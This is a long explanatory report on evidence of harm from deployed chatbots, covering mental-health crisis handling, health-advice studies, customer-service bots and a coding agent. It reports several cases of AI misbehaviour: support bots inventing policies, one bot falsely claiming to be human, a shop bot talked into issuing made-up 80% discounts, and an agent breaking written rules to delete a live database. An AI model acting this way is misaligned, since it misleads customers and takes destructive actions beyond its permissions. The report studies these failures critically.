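The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks, and half were put on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, significantly more than in the waiting group. A waiting list is an easy comparison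 to beat, because people on it know they are not being treated. The researchers had also trained Therabot on therapy dialogues, and staff watched its conversations and could step in. The trial shows that a supervised chatbot can help people in distress, but it provides little reassurance about an unsupervised companion app that earns more when its users stay longer.

These results suggest that average effects over a few weeks are small or positive, but they do not rule out severe harm to a small minority. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would have about a 9% chance of including at least one such user.

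### How well newer models handle a crisis

OpenAI tested the GPT-5 update of October 2025 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated grader rated 91% of the replies acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. On conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share rated acceptable rose from 27% to 92%.

Clinicians saw a smaller improvement. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model with GPT-4o, and they found 52% fewer undesirable replies on suicide and self-harm and 39% fewer on other mental health emergencies. The two sets of figures use different models as the baseline, so they need not match. The clinicians' figures are safer to rely on, because the grader scored replies against the same rules that OpenAI had trained the model to follow. But the clinicians agreed with each other only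 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, which limits how reliable any of these scores can be.

OpenAI also said that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations. Seven months later, it announced that further work had improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. If that figure is taken literally, ChatGPT must have given the intended reply in at most two-thirds of cases in the newer test before the May 2026 update, because a success rate above 67% cannot rise by half without passing 100%. The newer test was probably harder, and its failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary chats. Still, a reader of the October post could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem of long conversations.

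The May update also introduced safety summaries, short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. With them, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, gave safe responses 39% more often in suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations. OpenAI's graders scored the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes, which could make the chatbot treat a healthy user as suicidal.

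OpenAI produced all of these results itself, using tests that outsiders cannot repeat. The tests measure whether the model wrote the reply OpenAI wanted, but not whether the person was safer afterwards. Deployment Simulation does not measure that either, because it stops after one reply.

### What companies and governments have changed

Character.AI made the most drastic change: in October 2025 it announced a ban on open-ended conversations between its bots and users under 18. The ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and a teenager who gives a false birth date may get the adult version.

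OpenAI chose to restrict teenagers' accounts instead of closing them. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which also notify parents when the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour so that it could apply teenage settings to people who had not given their real age. OpenAI reports "encouraging engagement" with the parental controls but has not said how many families use them or what happened after the alerts. Because parents have to set up the controls, the controls are least likely to protect a teenager whose parents don't know that he confides in a chatbot. In February the company said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact in advance whom OpenAI could notify.

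Crisis routing moves a conversation to a different model when the system detects acute distress. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a plan to send such conversations to the company's reasoning models because they followed safety rules more consistently. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described sending many of them instead to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, so that users would not have to wait. OpenAI had also just retrained its default model for these conversations. If the system fails to detect the distress, the conversation stays with the model already handling it.

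OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Many of the plaintiffs blame this model. Replies encouraging dependence rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which suggests that the behaviour can return in a successor, even after OpenAI reported cutting it by about 80% in October 2025. The two measurements may use different rules, so it is unclear how much of the earlier improvement was lost.

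In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and monitor their effects on children. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry's main value may be access to internal data, which independent researchers lack.

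California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not. Operators must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

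The law deals directly with bots that pose as humans, but only lightly with users' dependence on chatbots. A reminder that a chatbot is software does little for someone who already knows that and prefers it, as Adam Raine apparently did. Evidence on the crisis procedures will also be slow to arrive, because operators' first annual reports to the state are not due until July 2027. Those reports must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services, but a high number would not show that the referrals worked, since by OpenAI's count ChatGPT referred Raine more than 100 times.

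## Chatbots used for health advice

Bad health advice is easier to measure than emotional dependence because doctors can agree in advance on what a patient with given symptoms should do. Researchers can also give a chatbot the same case twice, once directly and once through an ordinary person, to see how much the person changes the result. In the largest study of this kind, three models named a relevant illness in about 95% of cases when given the details directly, while people using the same models did so in about a third.

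### The same cases with and without a user

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Other scenarios involve gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold.

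Participants had to choose a health service, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had already agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others, who did not know those answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before replying. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full text of every scenario directly to the models.

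| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Relevant condition came up in a user's chat | Chose the right service alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies a success rate of nearly half. One possible reason is that an NHS page lists symptoms the reader may not have thought about, while a chatbot mostly responds to the ones the user mentions.

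The gap was much smaller for the choice of service. That choice matters more than naming the condition, because the student with the headache can survive without knowing what he has if he gets to hospital. Fewer than 44.2% of chatbot users chose the right service, about the same as in the control group. The models alone averaged only 56.3%, so even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place.

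### Where the information was lost

The first problem was that a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of chats, compared with 95% of cases when the model saw the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 chats that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Seven of these users supplied more later, either because the model asked or on their own initiative. One user with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

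The second loss, between the chat and the final answer, was larger. Relevant conditions came up in 69% of chats but appeared in at most 34.5% of final answers. If users had kept every relevant suggestion, they would have easily beaten the control group. But the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, only 34% of which were on the doctors' list, and users had to pick out the relevant ones. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

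The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another recommended calling a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency line in the same chat, although the participants were in Britain.

In the best-known example, two people with the headache scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. It told one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The paper notes that only the second user said the headache had come on suddenly, which is one of the main signs doctors look for in this kind of bleed. A doctor would have asked the first user about this, but GPT-4o recommended rest without asking, even though a stiff neck and sensitivity to light were already reasons for caution. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes Bean as saying that "very small words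 make very big differences", and press coverage stressed a less important difference, that the first user wrote of a "terrible" headache and the second of the "worst headache ever".

Users could not easily tell that the chatbot had failed to help. People who had used GPT-4o made no better decisions than the control group, but they were more likely to recommend chatbots for medical questions.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

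Developers often cite scores on questions from doctors' licensing exams as evidence of a model's medical skill. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on 236 such questions about the conditions in the study's scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people handled the scenarios with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

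Simulated patients did not predict the results well either. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use plain language and behave as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their answers also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. They also had trouble naming a condition in different scenarios from the ones people found hard.

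This is a problem for any developer that replaces users with a model to save time. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation avoids part of the problem because it uses real users' messages, with their omissions intact. But it doesn't measure what users take from the reply, where this study found the larger loss.

### What newer models may have fixed

Participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had phased out the tested model and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. The company cited internal data.

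Outside tests also suggest that newer models can do well when the question is clear. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems, including on triage, the judgement of how urgently someone needs care. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in seven of 150 replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 and Grok 4.1 in 20. The error rates were higher among each model's 50 high-risk replies, with four, eight and 11 errors respectively.

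Nobody in that test had to decide which symptoms to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of LLMs have this flaw because they begin after someone has turned a patient's vague complaint into a well-organised case. A better model helps only if it can turn the complaint into such a case itself.

Google has tried to build a chatbot that asks for details before answering. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people who asked about their own health. In a randomised comparison, participants found this chatbot more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. Because people asked about their own health, the studies are closer to real use than the Oxford scenarios, and asking questions directly addresses the first loss. But the comparison measured users' opinions, and the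 GPT-4o group in the Oxford study also thought well of a chatbot that had not improved their decisions.

Participants in the Oxford study were paid £2.25 to act out symptoms they did not have, a weakness that testing newer models would not fix. People in real pain can describe it without a script and have a much stronger reason to read the reply carefully, but they may also be frightened and less able to think clearly. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, so the study is better evidence that users lose information than of how much they lose at home.

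### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 60 short cases and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who says it's nothing serious. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

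Three physicians set the correct answers, and half of the cases had a single correct answer. ChatGPT Health made most of its errors at the two extremes.

| Correct advice | Replies | Correct | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | All too urgent, though none said to go to the emergency department |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | Few errors |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | Mixed |
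| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | All not urgent enough |

In the other half of the cases, physicians considered two neighbouring levels reasonable, and only three of 480 replies fell below the lowest level they thought safe. A reassuring or alarming comment from a friend made the chatbot more likely to change its advice in these borderline cases, but the new advice was usually still within the acceptable range. The study found no significant effect of race or sex, though it was too small to rule one out. A banner offering crisis support appeared in only four of 14 cases about suicidal thoughts.

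News reports focused on the finding that ChatGPT Health failed to send 52% of emergencies to hospital. That figure represents 33 errors in 64 replies about only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 replies right. Including those replies lowers the share of missed emergencies to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in use, because both depend heavily on which illnesses the researchers chose.

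ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies that were already obvious but had trouble with those that were still getting worse. In one asthma case, its response identified rising carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. The test scored a single reply, but the company said the product is designed for follow-up questions (Word & Brown, *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, 2026). OpenAI has also said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's launch announcement, which listed advice on how urgently to see a clinician among the product's purposes.

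### How much the test format mattered

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Australia examined the objection about format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They varied how the patient described the problem and whether the model had to answer with a single urgency level or could write freely. The table shows how often the models' advice on the four emergency cases scored as not urgent enough.

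| | Model picks one level | Model writes freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Wording closer to a patient's | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The free-form replies scored worst, but they were often more sensible than their scores suggest. For the diabetic patient who had no test results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. The scoring reduced this to "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and counted it as a miss.

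The doctors also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay treatment for the emergencies the chatbot missed. But a physician on the Australian team did not agree that immediate emergency care was the only defensible advice for the asthma patient. If that physician is right, most of the 33 errors are open to dispute.

The diabetic case is harder to dismiss because both teams treat it as an emergency. ChatGPT Health was given laboratory results in 16 versions of the case and still advised waiting in five. Claude Opus had a similar problem, recommending emergency care in only nine when the Australian team tested it on all 16 versions without laboratory results.

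The two teams make opposite predictions about real conversations. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results because patients leave things out and misapply advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a chatbot can ask for missing information, and that 60% of the free replies gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The Oxford transcripts partly support both. Of the 16 people who left out information at first, seven added some later, so a conversation can recover some of the missing information. But conditional advice also gives users more to do, and the Oxford users were poor at picking out the part of a reply that mattered. An experiment is still needed in which patients answer the chatbot's questions and researchers record where they decide to go for care.

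### Chatbots under clinical supervision

In a study at one hospital, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every chat. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that no physician had to stop a chat under the study's preset safety rules, although physicians corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but with only 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study also had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

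Another approach is to give the model to clinicians instead of patients. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to give its clinicians feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda arrived at this tool. Penda began with rule-based software, which could not handle the variety of cases, and then tried an early tool based on a language model. It saw some qualitative improvements in care after clinicians received that tool's feedback. Penda then redesigned the tool to step in at important decisions without producing so many alerts that staff would ignore them, and worked with clinicians to get them to use it. The early improvements are modest evidence of benefit, and the history is more useful for showing how much work it took to fit the model to the clinic.

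Supervision by a clinician changes the conditions that led to both losses in the Oxford study. A clinician knows that the onset of a headache matters and will ask about it. She can also examine the patient and reject a bad suggestion, while a person at home has to judge the reply with the same limited knowledge that led them to ask. The tool in the clinics also gives feedback at a set point in the consultation, so a worried patient does not have to think of consulting it.

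Medical training alone does not ensure that people use an AI's good advice. Bean and colleagues cite one earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. This may be why Penda put so much effort into getting its staff to use the tool.

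### Documented harm to patients

The best-documented injury is a case of bromide poisoning. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3.

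The blood test leaves little doubt that the man was poisoned, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT told him or how he phrased the question. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so a reply that was correct about chemistry could have been disastrous as dietary advice. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake. He found that the problem was now what they left out, which is harder for a user to notice.

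Lawsuits are weaker evidence until a court has examined the records. One wrongful death suit, reported by IBTimes UK, alleges that ChatGPT coached a patient with epilepsy to stop taking medication. The headache advice and the ChatGPT Health errors show that a chatbot can give dangerous advice, but they are even weaker evidence of harm because no patient was involved.

The patient safety organisation ECRI named AI chatbots the most significant health technology hazard of 2026, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. That ranking reflects expert concern, not a count of injuries. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found no reports of serious harm attributable to the tools in the four studies it reviewed. Those tools followed fixed rules, however, so their record is weak evidence about the safety of chatbots that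 write their own replies.

Harm of this kind would be easy to miss. If someone rests in a dark room on a chatbot's advice and dies of a haemorrhage, the hospital records the haemorrhage and may never learn about the chat. Research has not filled this gap. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of whether people follow chatbots' advice mostly asked what people intended to do rather than observing what they did. AppleInsider's *New Apple health study wants to find out how much you trust* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Apple began a year-long study of how people trust AI and use it for health advice. The study could help if it records whether participants went to a doctor as well as whether they trusted the reply.

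## Chatbots that answer customers for a company

A customer-service chatbot answers questions about one company's orders, fares or accounts. Its errors should be easier to catch than bad health advice, because the company wrote the rules and can look up the right answer. Customers often have no way to check the chatbot's reply, and they have good reason to treat it as coming from the company.

### How a support bot works and where it breaks

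Suppose a customer asks the shoe shop's chatbot whether she can return boots after 40 days because a sole has split. The software first searches the shop's help pages for passages similar to her question and adds the closest matches to the model's input, a step called retrieval. The model then writes a reply based on those passages, following the shop's system prompt. If the bot can't resolve her request, it should transfer her to a member of staff.

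Retrieval can fail even when every page is accurate. The search might find the thirty-day return limit but miss a separate page on faulty goods, and the model will then tell a customer with a faulty item that she is too late to return it. If last year's policy is still among the pages, the answer may depend on which version the search ranks first. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may make up a plausible rule, an error known as a hallucination.

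A company can use the system prompt to instruct the model never to invent a rule, but the model may not comply, and a persistent customer can sometimes talk it into ignoring that instruction. The prompt also covers only the situations its writer thought of.

The handoff to a person can also fail, either because the bot doesn't detect that it can't handle a request or because no one is available to take over. Wang and colleagues list failed handoffs as a separate type of failure in their study of incidents involving agents. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has warned that poorly designed chatbots can mishandle disputes and make staff hard to reach, according to EURweb's *Is That Customer Service Agent AI?* Companies often install chatbots to save on staff, which gives them a motive to neglect the handoff.

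### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in the small claim that followed, includes both texts.

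Moffatt bought a ticket in each direction and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The wording is Rivers's description of what the argument implied, though later accounts often attribute the idea to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website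 and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers also rejected a defence based on the airline's contract terms, because Air Canada never supplied the text.

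To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this and awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The award appears to be C$10 too low, because the two fares listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 and Rivers used a total of C$1,630.36.

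### How far the ruling reaches

A tribunal that hears small claims of up to C$5,000 decided the case, Mondaq notes, and Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, and a company that produced its contract terms might do better. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the case with establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems tell customers. Still, it is hard to see why a business should answer for a false statement on a web page but not for the same statement in a chat window, and courts elsewhere may well agree. Insurers already treat the risk as real. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched cover for companies whose customers sue over AI errors.

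The case is weaker evidence about language models because, as the law firm McMillan observes in *A Word of Caution*, the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Moffatt's chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may have repeated text that an employee had written. This made no difference to the tribunal, but a scripted mistake is easier to find and correct than one that a language model made up.

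### The policy that "Sam" invented

The support bot for Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, is a clearer example of a chatbot inventing a policy. In April 2025, some Cursor users found that switching devices logged them out. When they asked for help, a bot called "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy, which did not exist. eWeek quotes one message as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

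The story spread on the forums Hacker News and Reddit, and some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

The false policy also helped to hide that bug, because customers who believed the logouts were deliberate had no reason to report a fault. The bot was closing complaints that could have helped the company find the bug. Even software developers could not tell from the email that the rule was false. They found out by comparing their experiences in public, which customers of an airline or a bank rarely do.

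Another Cursor customer told Goldman that support had sent her the same canned reply several times about an error that never cleared. She suspected that AI had written it, and she stopped using the product. If she was right, the system failed to hand her case to a person, even though a repeated complaint is one of the easiest signals for software to detect.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, the New York City Mayor's Office announced a pilot chatbot to help business owners with city rules (*Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2023). Reporters from the news sites The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it said some illegal practices were allowed. It told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash.

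Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had seen the danger. He mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and said "That can't happen to government" (The Markup, 2024). After the reporters published their findings, the city kept the bot online and strengthened its warning. The new warning told users to "always double-check" the answers and not to treat them as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024).

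Rivers had objected to making customers do this checking. A prominent warning could still help a deployer in court, because it makes relying on the bot look less reasonable. It helps the user much less, because a shopkeeper who has to read the official page anyway gains little from the chatbot. It also does not help a waiter who loses his tips because his employer followed the bot's advice, since the waiter never saw the warning. The reporters' tests exposed a weakness in the chatbot, but they do not show that any employer acted on its advice or that anyone was harmed.

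The bot was still unreliable in 2025. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a test in which auditors asked the bot about business rubbish collection. It replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked the identical question again. The bot also failed on "kid 5 year old" but handled "5 year old kid", which is a problem for people who are still learning English.

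The city claimed that the bot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors found that the city had not counted all the questions people asked, and counting them lowered the rate for August 2025 to between 84.8% and 92.7%. Users gave a thumbs up or down to 70 of about 2,200 answers in July and August, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction, while the city preferred to divide the negative ratings by all responses, which gave about 2%. Neither figure is very informative, because people who click a button may be unusually annoyed, and the lack of a rating does not mean the answer was right.

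Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who inherited the bot, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it cost about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### Getting the same task right every time

An average accuracy of around 90% sounds respectable, but it can conceal the inconsistency that the auditors found. If a task succeeds with probability *p*, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of *k* successes in a row is

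*p*ᵏ

If a bot handles a certain refund request correctly nine times out of ten, the chance that it handles all eight of eight such requests correctly is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. For this reason, Tau-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, measures success over repeated attempts.

The same formula applies to one customer who asks several questions. At the auditors' rates, a New York business owner who asked eight questions would have had between a 27% and a 55% chance of getting eight accurate answers. If each answer had a 95% chance of being accurate, the chance would be 66%.

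Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose two bots each answer 90% of requests correctly. The first always succeeds on nine kinds of request and always fails on the tenth, perhaps because a help page is out of date. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any request. Over eight attempts at each kind of request, the first bot gets 90% of the kinds right every time, while the second gets only 43% right every time. The shop could fix the first bot by correcting the help page. Real bots fall somewhere between the two, and a deployer can find out where by running each test question several times.

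Asking again can help a customer when the failure is obvious, as when New York's bot responded that it had no information. It helps less when the bot gives two confident but conflicting answers, because the customer still doesn't know which to believe.

### Bots that can change an order

A chatbot's false promise costs the company less if the bot has no power to carry it out. In early 2026, the owner of a British online shop described a customer who had spent an hour getting its chatbot, which was meant only to answer questions, to offer a discount. The customer had the bot demonstrate its skill with percentages and pretended to be impressed. The bot made up a code for 25% off, then later raised the discount to 80%. The customer placed an £8,000 order. When the owner asked him to cancel it, he threatened to sue, and the owner cancelled it himself.

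This account comes from the owner, was covered in Russia by Championat in *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*, and does not explain how the customer ordered with a code that did not exist. If it is accurate, the shop avoided a £6,400 loss because a person could step in before the sale went through. A bot able to create working codes or issue refunds could have completed the deal by itself. The customer would also have a weaker case than Moffatt, who asked an honest question and had no reason to doubt the reply.

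Bots with some power over accounts can also work. An American Express cardholder who wanted to fix a double payment posted screenshots of a chat with "David", which claimed to be human but wrote a haiku on request. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Chatbot Pretends To Be Human, Customer Exposes It*, the deception annoyed the cardholder, but the problem was solved. The screenshots are unverified and don't show whether the bot corrected the payment or passed the request to staff.

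More companies will face these questions as it becomes normal for agents to have write access. PYMNTS reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, has told its members to prepare procedures for agents that act beyond what the user intended.

Liability also depends on who supplied the bot. In November 2026, Citibank joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in making customers responsible for anything done by an outside AI agent they let into their accounts, even if the agent makes a mistake or is hacked. A customer who thought her assistant could only read her balance would still be responsible if it did more. Customers who use Citibank's own AI tools take on no extra liability, TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports. This division fits the reasoning in Moffatt, because the bank is responsible for the tools it chose.

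### Stolen access through Salesloft Drift

A chat product can expose a company's customers even if every reply is correct. Drift, owned by the software company Salesloft, put chatbots on corporate websites. To be useful, it had to connect to its clients' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. Each connection used a token, a credential that lets one program into another without a password.

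Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. From there they reached Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August the attackers exported large amounts of data from client companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Larsen, who works for Google's threat intelligence group, told The Record that there were at least 700 victims. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

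The chatbot's model made no error. The attackers did not use prompt injection or need to talk to the chatbot. Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, according to SecurityWeek. This may be true of the chat software, but the tokens were in Drift's cloud systems, and Salesloft was responsible for protecting them.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, describes the attack in detail from the client's side. It had used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it. On 17 August the attackers copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job to hide the theft. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare six days later. Some customers had pasted credentials into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced all the tokens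 and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

At other companies, the exposed customer data was more sensitive. The Record reports that at Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment service, the intruders accessed government IDs, account numbers and dates of birth, but stole no money. These customers could not have protected themselves by distrusting a chatbot's answers, and many may never have used one.

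Salesloft is now retiring Drift and referring Drift's clients to 1mind, another AI company. Salesloft presented the decision as part of a partnership with 1mind, and Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026) dates the announcement to March 2026.

### How serious the losses are

Most errors by support bots cost little and are reversible, because the company can honour the promise or refund the money, and it often has a log of the chat. But getting an error corrected takes effort. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first refund request to the decision, and few people would pursue C$650 that far.

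Customers are also more likely to discover some errors than others. If a bot wrongly promises a refund, the customer will find out, but if it wrongly refuses one, she may give up. The company then keeps her money, receives no complaint, and may record the chat as a success. Suppose a bot handles 10,000 chats a day and wrongly refuses a £20 refund in one of every 50. Customers lose £4,000 a day in total, though no single loss is worth a lawsuit. A company that reads only complaints will miss most of these errors, so it also needs to check a random sample of the chats in which the bot refused something.

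The exceptions depend mostly on what the deployer has connected to the bot. The shoe shop could let its bot propose refunds while ordinary software checks the order, caps the amount and sends anything larger to a clerk. A customer who spent an hour persuading the bot would then get no more than the cap. The shop could also limit the bot's token to the order records it needs and replace it regularly, so that a stolen token exposes fewer records and works for less time.

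## Coding agents with access to live systems

A coding agent can run almost any command a programmer could type, using whatever passwords and keys it finds on the programmer's computer, while a customer-service bot usually has access to only a few kinds of record. In April 2026, an agent used one such key to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS recovered its data about two days later because its hosting provider kept a copy elsewhere. The agent had violated written rules, but several ordinary safeguards were also missing or incomplete, and a company can fix those without waiting for a better model.

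### Nine seconds at PocketOS

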